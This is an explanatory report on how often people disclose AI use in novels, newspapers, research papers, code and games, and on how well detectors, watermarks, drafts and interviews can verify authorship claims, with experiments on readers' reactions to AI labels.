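Authors must tell Amazon KDP about AI-generated content when they publish a new book and when they republish an edited one. The form, introduced in 2023, asks whether they used AI tools to create text, images or translations. Those who answer yes for text then select whether AI generated some sections or the entire work, and whether they edited the output extensively or made few or no edits.

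An author's answer to Amazon's question about AI use doesn't appear on the product page and has no effect on royalties or search ranking, according to *KDP AI Content Policy*, a guide from ScribeCount, a company that sells software to authors. Amazon has kept the 2023 wording of its AI disclosure rule, but in 2026 it capped the number of new titles an author may publish at two a week in each format, according to Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026).

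None of the 14,419 self-published novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues sampled was publicly labelled as to whether it contained AI text. Some authors may have reported their AI use accurately to Amazon, but how many did is unknown outside the company. Detector errors could change the estimate of how many of the novels contain AI text, but not the number of public disclosures.

Some readers look for signs of AI use when a book has no label. Dibia (2026) examined 863 reviews that gave Amazon bestsellers three stars or fewer in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* Reviewers suspected AI authorship in 4.4% of them, and in 13 of the 37 reviews of books about generative AI. Some pointed to evidence such as pasted chatbot responses or an author who seemed not to exist, while others used "AI-generated" as an insult for dull writing. Shoppers can easily miss these warnings. One book averaged 4.1 stars even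 though half of its critical reviews mentioned AI authorship.

### Newspapers

The best measurement of disclosure in news comes from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025, and ran them through Pangram, the detector that Chakrabarty's team used on novels. Some members of Russell's team work for the company that makes Pangram. The detector labelled 9.1% of the articles as wholly or partly AI-generated. The researchers then read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found a disclosure of AI use in seven (3.5%).

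Detector errors can't explain much of this gap. An independent test found that Pangram had a false positive rate of 0.08%. At that rate it would have wrongly flagged about 150 articles, less than 1% of the roughly 17,000 it flagged. In a separate comparison, a rival detector, GPTZero, labelled only 78% of the texts that Pangram had labelled as AI the same way. Even if the other 22% of flagged articles were all false positives, and none of them had a disclosure, the disclosure rate would be only 4.5%. Any machine text that Pangram missed would make true use higher than 9.1%.

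A bigger uncertainty is how many flagged articles needed a disclosure. Pangram labelled 43% of them as mixed, and the reporters of some of these may only have asked a model to smooth their sentences. Even if only the wholly generated articles needed a disclosure, they were as common in the sample as among all flagged articles, and all seven disclosures were among them, the disclosure rate would be about 6%.

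Pangram's *Is AI Writing the News?* found few disclosures, all in stories about weather and air quality. Newspapers can openly automate such routine reports without embarrassing anyone. Opinion pieces are more sensitive because readers assume that the named author holds the opinion and wrote the piece. Russell and colleagues found AI text in 4.6% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of other articles at three leading national newspapers, and they describe its use in opinion pieces as almost completely undisclosed.

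AI News Audit's *Updates* (2026) reports that the team has since added articles up to 12 June 2026 and re-scored the collection with a newer version of Pangram, but it gives no new disclosure rate. AI use has probably grown. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) compares detectors on 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from 10 and 11 November 2026, and Pangram labelled 188 of them as AI. That is about twice the 2025 share, although articles chosen to test detectors may not represent the press as a whole.

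### Research papers

Disclosure is even rarer in academic journals than in newspapers, though journals have clearer rules. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals and found that 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use. They then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 disclosures in the methods or acknowledgements, a rate of about 0.1%. The rate had risen to only 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025.

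He and Bu estimated AI use with a statistical method that compares the wording of a large group of papers with typical human and machine writing. It estimates the share of AI text in the whole group but does not classify individual papers. In early 2025 this share was about 40 times the disclosure rate, which puts it at roughly 17%. He and Bu describe the result as 40 papers with signs of AI for each one that disclosed it, but the method estimates the share of text, not the share of papers. If AI text made up a quarter of each affected paper, about 68% of papers would have contained some, and the ratio would be nearer 160 to 1.

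Other errors inflate the ratio. The method can mistake formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, for machine writing. Even if people wrote half the apparent AI text, the ratio would still be 20 to 1. The method also can't distinguish text that AI polished from text it generated. A few journals collect disclosures through their submission systems or in cover letters, where He and Bu would not have seen them.

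Disclosure is far more common in computer science, at least when conferences give authors a designated place for it. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) examined papers from two large AI conferences. ICLR 2026 encouraged authors to describe their AI use in a separate section, and 64% of the 19,525 submitted papers contained a disclosure. EMNLP 2025 let authors disclose AI use in either the main text or a submission checklist, and 40% of its 3,216 accepted papers disclosed some use.

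Mohapatra and Pruthi did not estimate how many authors had used AI. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 816 researchers in which 81% had used it for some part of their research. The share of papers involving AI is probably higher, because most papers have several authors and use has grown. The 64% figure is therefore likely to be an undercount, though it is much closer to actual use than the journals' 0.43%.

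A high disclosure rate doesn't guarantee that the disclosures are informative. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions. According to the statement, a language model improved the grammar and flow, but all the ideas came from the authors. Shared authorship did not explain the repetition, and Pangram flagged the statement as AI-generated.

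### Code and games

Some coding agents, programs that write and save code for a developer, disclose their own involvement. According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), an agent can add itself to a commit as co-author through a "Co-authored-by" trailer. Claude Code does this by default, but users can turn it off. The number of these trailers therefore depends on the tools' default settings as much as on users' willingness to disclose AI use.

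*A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) reports that 4,738 of 36,710 software projects on GitHub contained configuration files for at least one of five AI tools. Of these, 3,392 had at least one commit that credited an AI tool, with 148,519 such commits in total. The other 28% had set up a tool but never credited it. Some of those developers may have turned off the line that credits the tool, and others may have hardly used the tool.

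A project needs only one credited commit to count towards the 72% of configured projects, so that figure doesn't measure how often AI-assisted code is disclosed. Most other uses of AI, such as copying a function from a chatbot or accepting a suggestion while typing, leave no trace unless the developer writes the trailer by hand. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found 48,563 agent commits in 1,219 projects through these signatures and treated all other commits as non-agent work, so any unsigned AI code ended up in the comparison group. In *Agent or Human?* (2026), Horikawa, Li and colleagues try to detect agent commits that carry no signature.

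The best figure for a disclosure tag that people had to add themselves comes from the Linux kernel, where about 10% of commits had one, but nobody measured how many of the other commits involved AI.

In games, by contrast, buyers see the disclosure. Since January 2024 Valve, which runs the online games shop Steam, has asked developers about AI-generated content before release and shown much of their answer on the game's store page. In July 2025 Ichiro Lambe of the research firm Totally Human Media counted 7,818 games with a disclosure, about 7% of Steam's catalogue. Nearly a fifth of the games released so far that year had one.

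These disclosures mostly concern pictures, not text, and there is no good independent estimate of how many games contain generated material. GDC's survey implies that about 7% of game workers make game assets with generative AI. Since most games have many contributors, the share of games with generated assets could be well above 7%. Still, nothing suggests that the gap between use and disclosure is as large as it is in journals, even though players are often hostile to AI and developers know that players will see the label.

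| Material | How people are asked to disclose | Disclosure | Estimated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-published novels, 2023–2026 | Private question from Amazon | None visible to readers | 37% of titles contain some AI text |
| US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | Most papers have no public rule | 3.5% of flagged articles | 9.1% of all articles |
| Journal papers, early 2025 | Journal's instructions to authors | 0.43% of papers | About 17% of text |
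| EMNLP 2025 papers | Main text or checklist | 40% of papers | Not measured |
| ICLR 2026 submissions | Separate section of the paper | 64% of papers | Not measured |
| Linux kernel, autumn 2026 | Tag described in the documentation | About 10% of commits | Not measured |
| Steam games, 2025 | Form before release; buyers see the answer | Nearly 20% of games | Not measured |

### Why people don't disclose

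Some people don't disclose AI use because they don't know they are supposed to, like many of the kernel contributors who left out the tag. Of the 200 newspapers in Russell's sample, 186 had no public AI policy, 12 allowed AI and two banned it, so most reporters may have had no rule to follow. Others don't know there is anything to disclose. Russell and colleagues found an article that Pangram classed as human-written except for a quotation, which the source had probably generated with AI before sending it to the reporter.

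He and Bu also suggest that authors are often unaware of journals' new policies, and their figures fit this explanation. Two-thirds of the papers with disclosures appeared in journals with an AI policy, but about 70% of all the journals had one. If those journals also published about 70% of all the papers, authors were no more likely to disclose AI use where a rule required it.

Many people know the rule but don't think it applies to what they did. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) describes a *Nature* survey of 5,229 academics in which more than 90% considered AI editing and translation acceptable under at least some conditions. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers which suggests that people leave out a disclosure when they have decided that the use was appropriate, or when everyone around them does the same. Some software projects openly take this view. Hora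 and Robbes report that the database project ClickHouse compares AI to a keyboard and requires no disclosure. The project behind the coding agent Goose tells contributors that it "would be odd" if they had not used AI.

Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it was to disclose AI use in 21 tasks, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Generating synthetic data scored 4.02, proposing hypotheses 3.54 and writing or editing code 2.96, while editing a paper for readability scored below 2.5. Respondents disagreed a great deal. Ratings were about half a point higher when the AI had done most of the work.

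Of the ICLR disclosures, 96.5% mention editing and only 2.1% mention synthetic data, though editing would rarely appear if authors disclosed only what they considered important. The difference is partly because editing is more common, but editing is also the safest use to admit. Authors seem to be trying to protect their reputations, since nearly half of the statements also list things they did not use AI for, the detail that survey respondents considered least necessary.

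Experiments show that readers often rate work lower after a disclosure, so fear of being marked down is a plausible reason for not disclosing AI use. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* reports that authors worry about how a disclosure statement will frame their use of AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that researchers who disclose using AI to translate may reveal to reviewers that they are not native English speakers, which could expose them to an existing prejudice. The game designer who told GDC about keeping quiet also feared other people's reactions.

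Other people deliberately hide their use of AI. The romance author who uses the name Coral Hart told *The Guardian* about writing 370 novels with AI since 2025 under 21 pen names, and advises other authors not to disclose their use, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). Hart talks openly about the method in interviews, but a reader who buys one of the novels has no way of connecting its pen name to Hart.

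A much-quoted poll is weak evidence of how many people would use AI without disclosing it, and almost no evidence about professional writers. *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI* (Cawley, 2026) reported in August 2026 that half of adults would publish such work without disclosing the AI's role, although they thought others should disclose it. The question was hypothetical, and most adults never publish anything for money. The AI vendor Use.AI, which benefits if undisclosed use seems normal, appears to have commissioned the poll.

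No study measures how much each of these four reasons contributes to the gap. But the contrast between journals and conferences suggests that deliberate deception is a minor cause in research. Computer scientists may be more relaxed about AI than other academics, and the ICLR papers are more recent than the journal papers, but neither difference seems large enough to explain a disclosure rate about 150 times as high. Many authors who say nothing in a journal would probably answer if asked. Deception may be a bigger part of the problem in self-publishing, where each sale depends on a reader's first impression and authors can change names at will.

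### How expecting a label changes the work

A disclosure rule can also affect how people work with AI, before anyone sees the label. *The Indirect Disclosure Effect* reports two experiments in which participants made pictures with an AI image generator under different disclosure conditions. When they expected a label to reveal the use of AI, most participants left the creative work to the generator. They feared that viewers would not recognise their contribution. Viewers noticed the difference in the finished pictures whether or not they saw a label.

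The same thing could happen with text, because most labels don't reflect effort. Suppose a novelist has generated a draft and could spend two months rewriting it. Under Amazon's definition, the book is AI-generated either way. If Amazon began showing shoppers only that label, the novelist would have less reason to rewrite the draft. Showing the more detailed answer Amazon already collects, such as "some sections, with extensive editing", would reduce the problem.

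However, writing differs from making pictures with a generator in ways that could weaken the effect. A writer can change any word directly, while somebody using an image generator mostly has to try another prompt. Novelists also have royalties and a reputation to protect, so they have more to lose from handing in careless work than participants in an experiment do. The participants also had to use AI, whereas a working writer who dreads the label can write the passage unaided, which is what many supporters of labels want, or use the model without disclosing it.

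### What raises disclosure

With automatic tags, people don't need to know or remember the disclosure rule. Coding agents can sign commit messages, which have no equivalent in prose. A developer whose agent does this has to take a deliberate step to hide it, and the number of signed commits suggests that many don't. But the signature shows only that the agent took part, not how much it wrote or whether a person checked the result. Projects also disagree about whether they want the signature. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that a quarter of popular, active GitHub projects keep instructions for agents in their main folder, and that these instructions conflict over AI attribution.

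Authors seem to disclose AI use most often when they are asked a narrow question in a fixed place. The disclosure rate was higher at ICLR, which had a separate section for it, than at EMNLP, which let authors choose between the main text and a checklist. Both rates were far higher than at journals with general instructions. These comparisons are between different groups of authors and don't come from an experiment, but the differences are all in the same direction. The wording of the request matters too. Only 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had a disclosure policy, and the policies of the major societies behind them don't specify what details a statement should include.

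Mohapatra and Pruthi propose asking about individual tasks. Disclosure would be compulsory for tasks with high ratings, such as generating data or proposing hypotheses, and optional for polishing prose. They also offer a template in which authors list what they used AI for, describe how they checked it and accept responsibility. Because most current statements are about editing, the change might lower the share of papers with a disclosure but make the remaining disclosures more useful. Authors could also copy the template's wording, as they did with a paragraph that appears in 95 papers, unless they have to fill in details specific to their own work.

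In January 2026, Valve similarly told developers that they need not disclose AI tools that only make their work more efficient, and should focus their disclosures on generated content that reaches players.

Visible enforcement gives people who would rather stay silent a reason to answer truthfully. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* that Pangram's users have recently been credited with helping to end a lucrative book deal and exposing AI use at *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. The German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its planned spring 2027 edition of a novel by Thélyson Orélien, citing undisclosed AI use. Such cases must frighten some authors, but there is no good evidence yet that they increase disclosure. They could also teach authors to conceal their use more carefully. Two of the 200 newspapers in Russell's sample banned AI outright,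 and Pangram still flagged an article in each.

Enforcement is more likely to produce honest answers if disclosing is safer than getting caught. Declaring AI editing does not usually disqualify a research paper, and Mohapatra and Pruthi note that the statement can later serve as evidence if a detector's result leads to a false accusation of something worse. The Nebula Awards disqualify nominees who admit to using a model. Under a rule like that, stricter checks might persuade some writers to work without a model, but would give nobody a reason to disclose using one.

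## Whether a claim about authorship can be checked

Someone who doubts an author's account of how a book was written can read it for signs of AI, run it through a detector, look for a watermark or ask to see drafts. Detectors and watermarks can give strong evidence that a model produced a passage. No method can prove that a person wrote a whole book unaided, which is what an accused author needs to show.

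### What readers can tell

Most people can't recognise machine-written text. Dibia summarises several earlier experiments, including six in which a total of more than 4,600 participants tried to tell AI-generated self-descriptions, such as dating profiles, from human ones. They were right 50% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Readers of poetry did slightly worse than chance, at 46.6%.

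People do no better with text that a person wrote and a model then revised. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, showed 214 LinkedIn users four posts each. One was a real post from before 2020, and a model had revised the other three. Calling every post altered would have been right 75% of the time, but participants judged 49% of the posts correctly, partly because they assumed a person had written a post when they weren't sure.

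People who use language models every day for writing are much better at recognising AI-generated text. In a 2025 experiment led by Jenna Russell, the majority vote of five such people was wrong about only one of 300 articles, and they could point to the wording that revealed the AI-generated ones. Five readers are a small group, and they might do worse with novels, since they judged non-fiction articles.

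These practised readers took flawless grammar as a sign of AI, while some of the Amazon reviewers in Dibia's study took bad grammar as a sign of it. An editor with the right experience could therefore be a useful judge of manuscripts, but an author can't easily find out whether a particular editor has that skill. By contrast, researchers can measure a detector's errors on thousands of texts.

### Detectors

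Many early detectors measured how predictable each word was to a language model and treated very predictable text as machine-written. Pangram, the detector that agents and publishers mostly use, learns from examples instead. Rubyan writes in *The Slop Janitor Cometh* that the company collected millions of documents, had AI produce "synthetic mirrors" of human writing, and trained its software to tell the two apart. If each imitation matches its original in subject and length, the software has to learn differences in style.

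A detector gives each text a score, and someone has to choose the score at which a text is flagged as machine-written. A lower threshold catches more machine text but also wrongly flags more human writers. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Becker Friedman Institute, 2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas therefore capped the share of human texts that each detector could wrongly flag, then compared the detectors. When they set the cap at 0.5%, Pangram still caught AI text effectively, while the other detectors became much worse at it.

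The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals* reports that Pangram missed no more than 2% of the texts from any of the four language models in the test. A free detector based on RoBERTa, an older language model, wrongly flagged between 30% and 69% of human texts. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on the choice of detector. Chicago Booth, the business school, reports that the commercial detectors were also less accurate on passages of under 50 words.

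In 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested Pangram and two rivals, GPTZero and Originality.ai, on human writing, on AI text generated from a prompt of a few words, and on AI text that imitated a particular author. The detectors caught the plain AI text almost perfectly but missed up to one in five of the imitations, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. In scientific writing they missed 24% to 29% of the imitations. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" on a wholly machine-written passage as a miss, so an editor would still have learned from some of the misses that a model was involved.

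Detectors work less well on rewritten text. *Commercial AI text detectors lack robustness for high-stakes environments* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a study in which a simple change to the language model made commercial detectors practically useless. Patrick Traynor, a computer scientist at the university, concluded that institutions can't use them to decide cases in which careers are at stake. The Chicago and Florida results are compatible, because a detector can be accurate on ordinary users' text and still fail against someone trying to evade it. The lack of a flag is therefore weak evidence that a determined cheat didn't use AI, but that doesn't make a flag any less reliable.

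Many manuscripts mix human and machine writing. Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, gives the example of a chapter in which the AI detector Pangram marks seven paragraphs as human, then 18 as AI, then one more as human. An editor learns more from these marks than from a single verdict on the whole chapter. But even if every mark is correct, the editor doesn't know whether the model drafted, polished or translated those 18 paragraphs, and most rules treat these uses differently.

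People who write in a second language have had particular reason to fear AI detectors. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test through seven detectors. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays but very few essays by American schoolchildren. People with a smaller vocabulary tend to choose more predictable words, which the detectors of the time treated as a sign of AI. The 61% figure is now out of date, and the study did not test Pangram.

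A detector with a low overall error rate can still have a high one for a minority of authors. If 5% of authors write in a second language, and a detector wrongly flags 10% of their books and nobody else's as machine-written, its overall false positive rate is 0.5%.

### How many flags are false

When a detector flags a book, the chance that its author is innocent differs from the detector's false positive rate, because it also depends on how many manuscripts are machine-written. Suppose a publisher runs 1,000 manuscripts through a detector that catches 90% of AI manuscripts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones.

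| Share written by AI | AI manuscripts flagged | Human manuscripts flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 of 200 | 8 of 800 | About 4% |
| 2% | 18 of 20 | About 10 of 980 | About 35% |

The detector is equally good in both rows. In the second, there are so many honest authors that 1% of them is more than half as many people as all the cheats it catches. If b is the share of manuscripts that AI wrote, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false positive rate, then

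share of flags that are false = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + d × b].

If the false positive rate is 0.04%, as Pangram has published, rather than 1%, only about 2% of the flags would be false even if AI wrote just 2% of the manuscripts. Friedman complains that people who dismiss detectors usually rely on outdated information or test short passages with a free tool. These figures largely support that complaint for long texts, provided the published rate also holds for the kind of book in question.

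A publisher doesn't know the share of AI manuscripts, and it often tests a book because somebody already suspects the author. If the suspicion has a good basis, such as a chatbot's reply left in the text, the author is more likely to have used AI than an author chosen at random, so a detector's flag is more convincing. But if a reader suspects a book because its prose is formulaic, and the detector flags it for the same reason, the flag adds no new evidence.

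Testing a book chapter by chapter creates more chances for error. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human chapters at random, a human-written novel of 40 chapters has a 33% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). In practice the errors probably cluster by author. Most novelists would have no chapters flagged, but one whose natural style resembles a chatbot's might have 15, which would look like overwhelming proof that the novelist had used one.

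### Watermarks

A watermark can provide firmer evidence than a detector because its false alarms depend on chance, not writing style, so a second-language writer runs no greater risk than anyone else. Suppose a simplified version of Google's SynthID-Text, with one number per token, raises a passage's average score from the usual 0.5 to 0.55. About 2% of unmarked 400-token passages (roughly 300 words) would score that high by chance. At 1,600 tokens, only about one in 30,000 would.

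AI companies keep their watermarking keys secret, because anyone who had one could forge the watermark or remove it. An outsider therefore can't check a text independently and has to trust the result from the company's own detection tool. European law now requires providers to offer such a tool. An editor usually doesn't know which model an author might have used, so checking one manuscript could mean trying several companies' tools.

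Text loses a watermark more easily than an image does because it has less room for one. An image of 512 by 512 pixels contains more than 786,000 colour values. Software can change many of them slightly and repeat the pattern across the picture without anyone noticing, so enough of the pattern may survive cropping or compression for the watermark to be detected. A 300-word passage has only about 400 tokens, each a word or part of one, and software can't change a word slightly in the way it can change a colour.

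Ordinary editing damages the pattern. Each SynthID-Text score depends on five tokens in a row, so an editor who replaces a fifth of the tokens at random leaves a signal at only about a third of the positions (0.8⁵). A detector then needs about nine times as much text to reach the same confidence. Translation removes the pattern completely because it changes every word. The pattern would survive copying, even if somebody retyped the passage by hand.

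A clear watermark is good evidence that a particular company's model produced the words. It doesn't identify who used the model, which matters when an author blames an editor for the machine-written text. A missing watermark is no evidence that a person wrote the text, because many models don't add one and people who run a model on their own computer can leave it out.

### Drafts, version histories and interviews

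Authors who want to defend themselves usually turn to records of their work. Several start-ups now sell software that records a writer's typing and revisions, including Workings, Blindproof and ObraVera. Some of these programs add a timestamp and a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. A hash with a reliable timestamp can prove that a text existed in a certain form on a certain date, but not who or what wrote it.

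Max Spero, who runs Pangram, points out that someone can fake a typing record by retyping a chatbot's text word for word or having a program type it (凤凰网, *AI写作指控席卷出版业*, 2026, a Chinese news report on a *WIRED* article). Spero sells a rival way of checking authorship, but his point is sound. Genuine records also have gaps, because writers move between documents and dictate notes into their phones.

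In November 2026 the novelist Kathryn O'Connor Mertens lost her agent after a British publisher, reportedly part of Penguin Random House, ran her manuscript through Pangram. According to a trade report that Friedman cites, she had offered 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans as proof that she wrote the book. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026) reports that she denies using AI and says she also has handwritten notes and research, but nobody has publicly settled whether she used it.

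Friedman argues that such records prove little, because good notes and early drafts are what a writer needs to get useful work out of a model. A novelist who is stuck can give them to a chatbot and ask it to repair a plot hole in chapter four or fix the pacing throughout. The 11 drafts would then be genuine, even though the last one contained AI text.

This is a good argument against counting drafts, but Friedman goes too far in concluding that they hardly matter. An investigator can trace the passages a detector flagged back through the drafts. If the same sentences appear in a reliably dated file from before ChatGPT's release, a chatbot almost certainly didn't write them. If they all first appear overnight in draft nine, the author needs to explain where they came from. Neither test works for a recent book if the author didn't keep the intermediate drafts.

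Records can also count against an author. The Montreal publisher Les Éditions du Boréal dropped Thélyson Orélien, whose novel had been longlisted for the Prix Goncourt, after an outside analysis found AI-related markers in the metadata of some files. Boréal said it couldn't establish exactly how he had used AI and that there might never be a definitive answer, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026). Metadata may show that an AI program handled a file without showing whether it wrote a chapter or corrected the punctuation. Friedman suspects that Orélien's early drafts hurt his case, so keeping every draft is a risk too.

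Interviews can expose contradictions in a writer's account. The crime novelist Jerry Falade, a chemistry doctoral student in Dallas, had a two-book deal with Macmillan's Minotaur imprint, reportedly worth more than $2 million, after an auction with 14 bidders. His agents withdrew the manuscript on 29 July 2026, after readers began to say it looked like AI. According to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), the agents said they had discussed AI use with Falade when they submitted the book and could no longer substantiate what he had told them, and indicated that parts of his account had changed. Falade says the story and its voice are his own, and that he has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages.

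A changed account is a reason for doubt, but people also misremember how they wrote something months or years earlier. How an interviewer asks also matters. Friedman suggests that a publisher with a worrying Pangram result might tell the author that AI has clearly been involved and add, "I'd like to understand how you used it". An author who used AI for editing can answer that honestly, but an author who used none can only give the same denial a liar would.

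### Accusations without proof

Publishers began to take these accusations seriously because of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard. She self-published it in February 2025, it became popular with readers on TikTok, and Hachette released it in Britain that November. In January 2026 a Reddit user who claimed to be a book editor wrote that the prose had the hallmarks of a language model. A YouTube video of nearly three hours making the same case drew more than 1.2 million views. Landymore reports in *Novel Pulled From Shelves After Author Is Accused of Using AI* that Spero then ran the book through Pangram, which classed 78% of it as AI-generated.

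*The New York Times* did its own analysis of *Shy Girl* with several detection tools. It found gaps in logic, too many melodramatic adjectives and a heavy reliance on groups of three, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*. Human writers have all these habits too. In March the newspaper took its evidence to Hachette, which soon cancelled the American edition and stopped selling the British one, which had sold 1,800 printed copies. Hachette said it had investigated at length and that it requires authors to disclose any use of AI.

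Ballard denies using AI and says that someone who edited the self-published version used it. Landymore describes this person as an editor Ballard hired, while Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) describes a friend who used AI without Ballard's knowledge. Ballard gave no further details, saying she was pursuing legal action.

If Ballard is right, the detector's result could be correct even though the accusation against her is false. Rewriting 78% of a novel goes far beyond normal copy-editing, but an editor who pasted every chapter into a chatbot could easily do it. A detector cannot show whether Ballard or the editor used AI, but the manuscript she sent to the editor might, if it survives and its date can be verified.

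Another problem with the 78% figure is that the text tested was apparently a pirated copy. In The Drey Dossier's *91 Percent Human*, a blogger reports that the text in Pangram's public report repeatedly included a piracy site's web address. Pirated copies usually have the same words as the edition they came from, so this doesn't refute the result, but the figure may not apply to the edition that Hachette edited and sold.

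Accusations spread quickly after that. The bestselling novelist Andrea Bartz told *WIRED* that she had foreseen a witch hunt in which anyone could accuse anyone. Critics alleged that AI had written "The Serpent in the Grove", a regional winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports that one of the judges, Sharma Taylor, was also accused of using AI for the story's blurb. Detectors are least reliable on short texts such as blurbs.

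In 2023 GPTZero wrongly flagged a history exam by William Quarterman, a final-year student at the University of California, Davis, as AI-written. He received a failing grade and had to answer to the university's honour court. Faitel writes in *More Human Than Human* that Quarterman cleared his name by presenting the edit history of his Google document and showing that GPTZero also flagged Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech and the Book of Genesis. A detector that looks for predictable words can easily flag famous texts, because they appear many times in language models' training data.

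Quarterman had two advantages over an accused novelist. He had written a short text in one document, so its history was nearly complete, and the university had a procedure for hearing his defence, which publishing lacks. In *You Will Be Accused of Using AI*, Illingworth (2026) quotes Falade's complaint that "no one asked me anything", although his agents say they had questioned him about AI. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) says it is possible, even likely, that Falade is telling the truth. The public evidence doesn't justify confidence either way.

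Publishers and agents can act without proof because they are making a business decision. A publisher that rejects an innocent author loses one book and has many others to choose from. If it publishes a generated novel, it may face a public scandal and be unable to claim copyright in much of the text. Dropping a flagged manuscript can therefore be rational even if there is a one in three chance that the flag is false, although the author suffers nearly all the harm from that error.

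Authors could in principle sue, but Friedman notes that none seems to have brought such a case against a publisher, agent or detection company, and gives the expense as one reason. Another is discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents. An author who had used a chatbot even for permitted research might not want to hand over the conversations.

### What reviewers mean by "AI-generated"

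Ordinary readers make the same accusation in reviews, often with less evidence. Dibia collected 863 critical Amazon reviews in February and March 2026, covering 78 bestsellers in eight categories, and had a language model score how strongly each one suggested that AI had written the book. Overall, 4.4% of the reviews suggested this, but the share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and below 6% for each of the other seven categories, which included gardening, American history and computer security.

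The 35.1% figure is fragile because it comes from only 37 reviews, and all 13 accusations were about three titles. Without the most-accused book, the rate in that category would be 21%. Dibia looked at the most helpful critical reviews, so the results describe the criticism shoppers are most likely to see rather than the opinions of all readers.

Dibia distinguishes two kinds of suspicion. In the first, "ambient" suspicion, readers use "AI-generated" as a general insult for writing that seems generic or repetitive. One reviewer said only that a celebrity's gardening handbook "feels like it was written by AI". Two reviewers made the accusation against books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so the accusation was certainly wrong.

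The second kind is "corroborated" suspicion, in which several reviewers of the same book independently point to concrete evidence. Reviewers of a guide to herbs, for example, complained that the author didn't exist, and one added that some photographs showed the wrong plants. At least two reviewers made accusations against each of eight books, but they cited evidence of how the book was made in only four of those cases. Even this evidence can mislead, because an author who is hard to trace may be using a pen name, and a reviewer may be repeating what an earlier one wrote.

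Of the 36 accusations that Dibia could classify by their main evidence, seven had no evidence. Another 19 were based on prose style, shallow content or poor writing, all of which also occur in text written without AI. Only seven were based mainly on visible AI output or an author who seemed not to exist. The remaining three were based on factual errors or a departure from the author's usual style.

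A book's subject also seems to affect how readers explain their disappointment. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13% also blamed AI if the book was about AI or machine learning, compared with 4.4% for books on non-technical subjects. Some of this difference may be justified, because books about AI may be more likely to contain AI text. But a person who writes a dull book about AI is probably also more likely to be falsely accused of using it than a person who writes a dull book on a non-technical subject.

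Books accused of being AI-generated did not rank lower on Amazon's bestseller lists than the others. Their median position was 5.5, compared with 7 for the rest. But the sample included only bestsellers, so the study can't show how many books never reached the lists because early reviewers had called them AI-generated.

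## What labels do to readers' judgements

An Amazon reviewer who calls a dull book AI-generated may be reacting to its prose, its subject or an earlier review. To isolate the effect of a label, researchers give people the same text and vary only who they say wrote it. They assign the labels at random, so any difference in ratings that is too large to be luck must come from the label.

When readers rate the same text or its author lower after learning that AI was used, researchers call the drop a disclosure penalty. A label can make readers enjoy a story less, trust its author less or doubt its claims, and any of these effects can occur without the others. For example, someone may enjoy a generated thriller and still think less of the person who published it. A label can also have no effect because the reader overlooks it or doesn't believe it.

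### Liking the text

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, who teach at American business schools, have run the largest set of experiments. Their 16 online experiments on creative writing involved 27,491 people, as Dolan reports in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (2026). Participants read a poem or a piece of fiction, usually by ChatGPT. The researchers told some of them that AI had written it and others that a person had. The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. At that rate, a story rated 5 out of 7 under a human label would get about 4.7 under an AI label.

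Raj and colleagues tried repeatedly to make the penalty disappear:

- They varied the characters. The penalty was smaller for stories about aliens in one experiment, but not in the next.
- They asked some people to judge coherence and objective quality instead of artistry, which made no difference.
- They had people read an article about AI's impressive emotional or intellectual abilities first. This didn't help either.
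- They gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture. The penalty grew in the first of four experiments and didn't change significantly in the other three.
- They described the text as the work of a person using AI. Readers penalised it about as heavily as text by AI alone.

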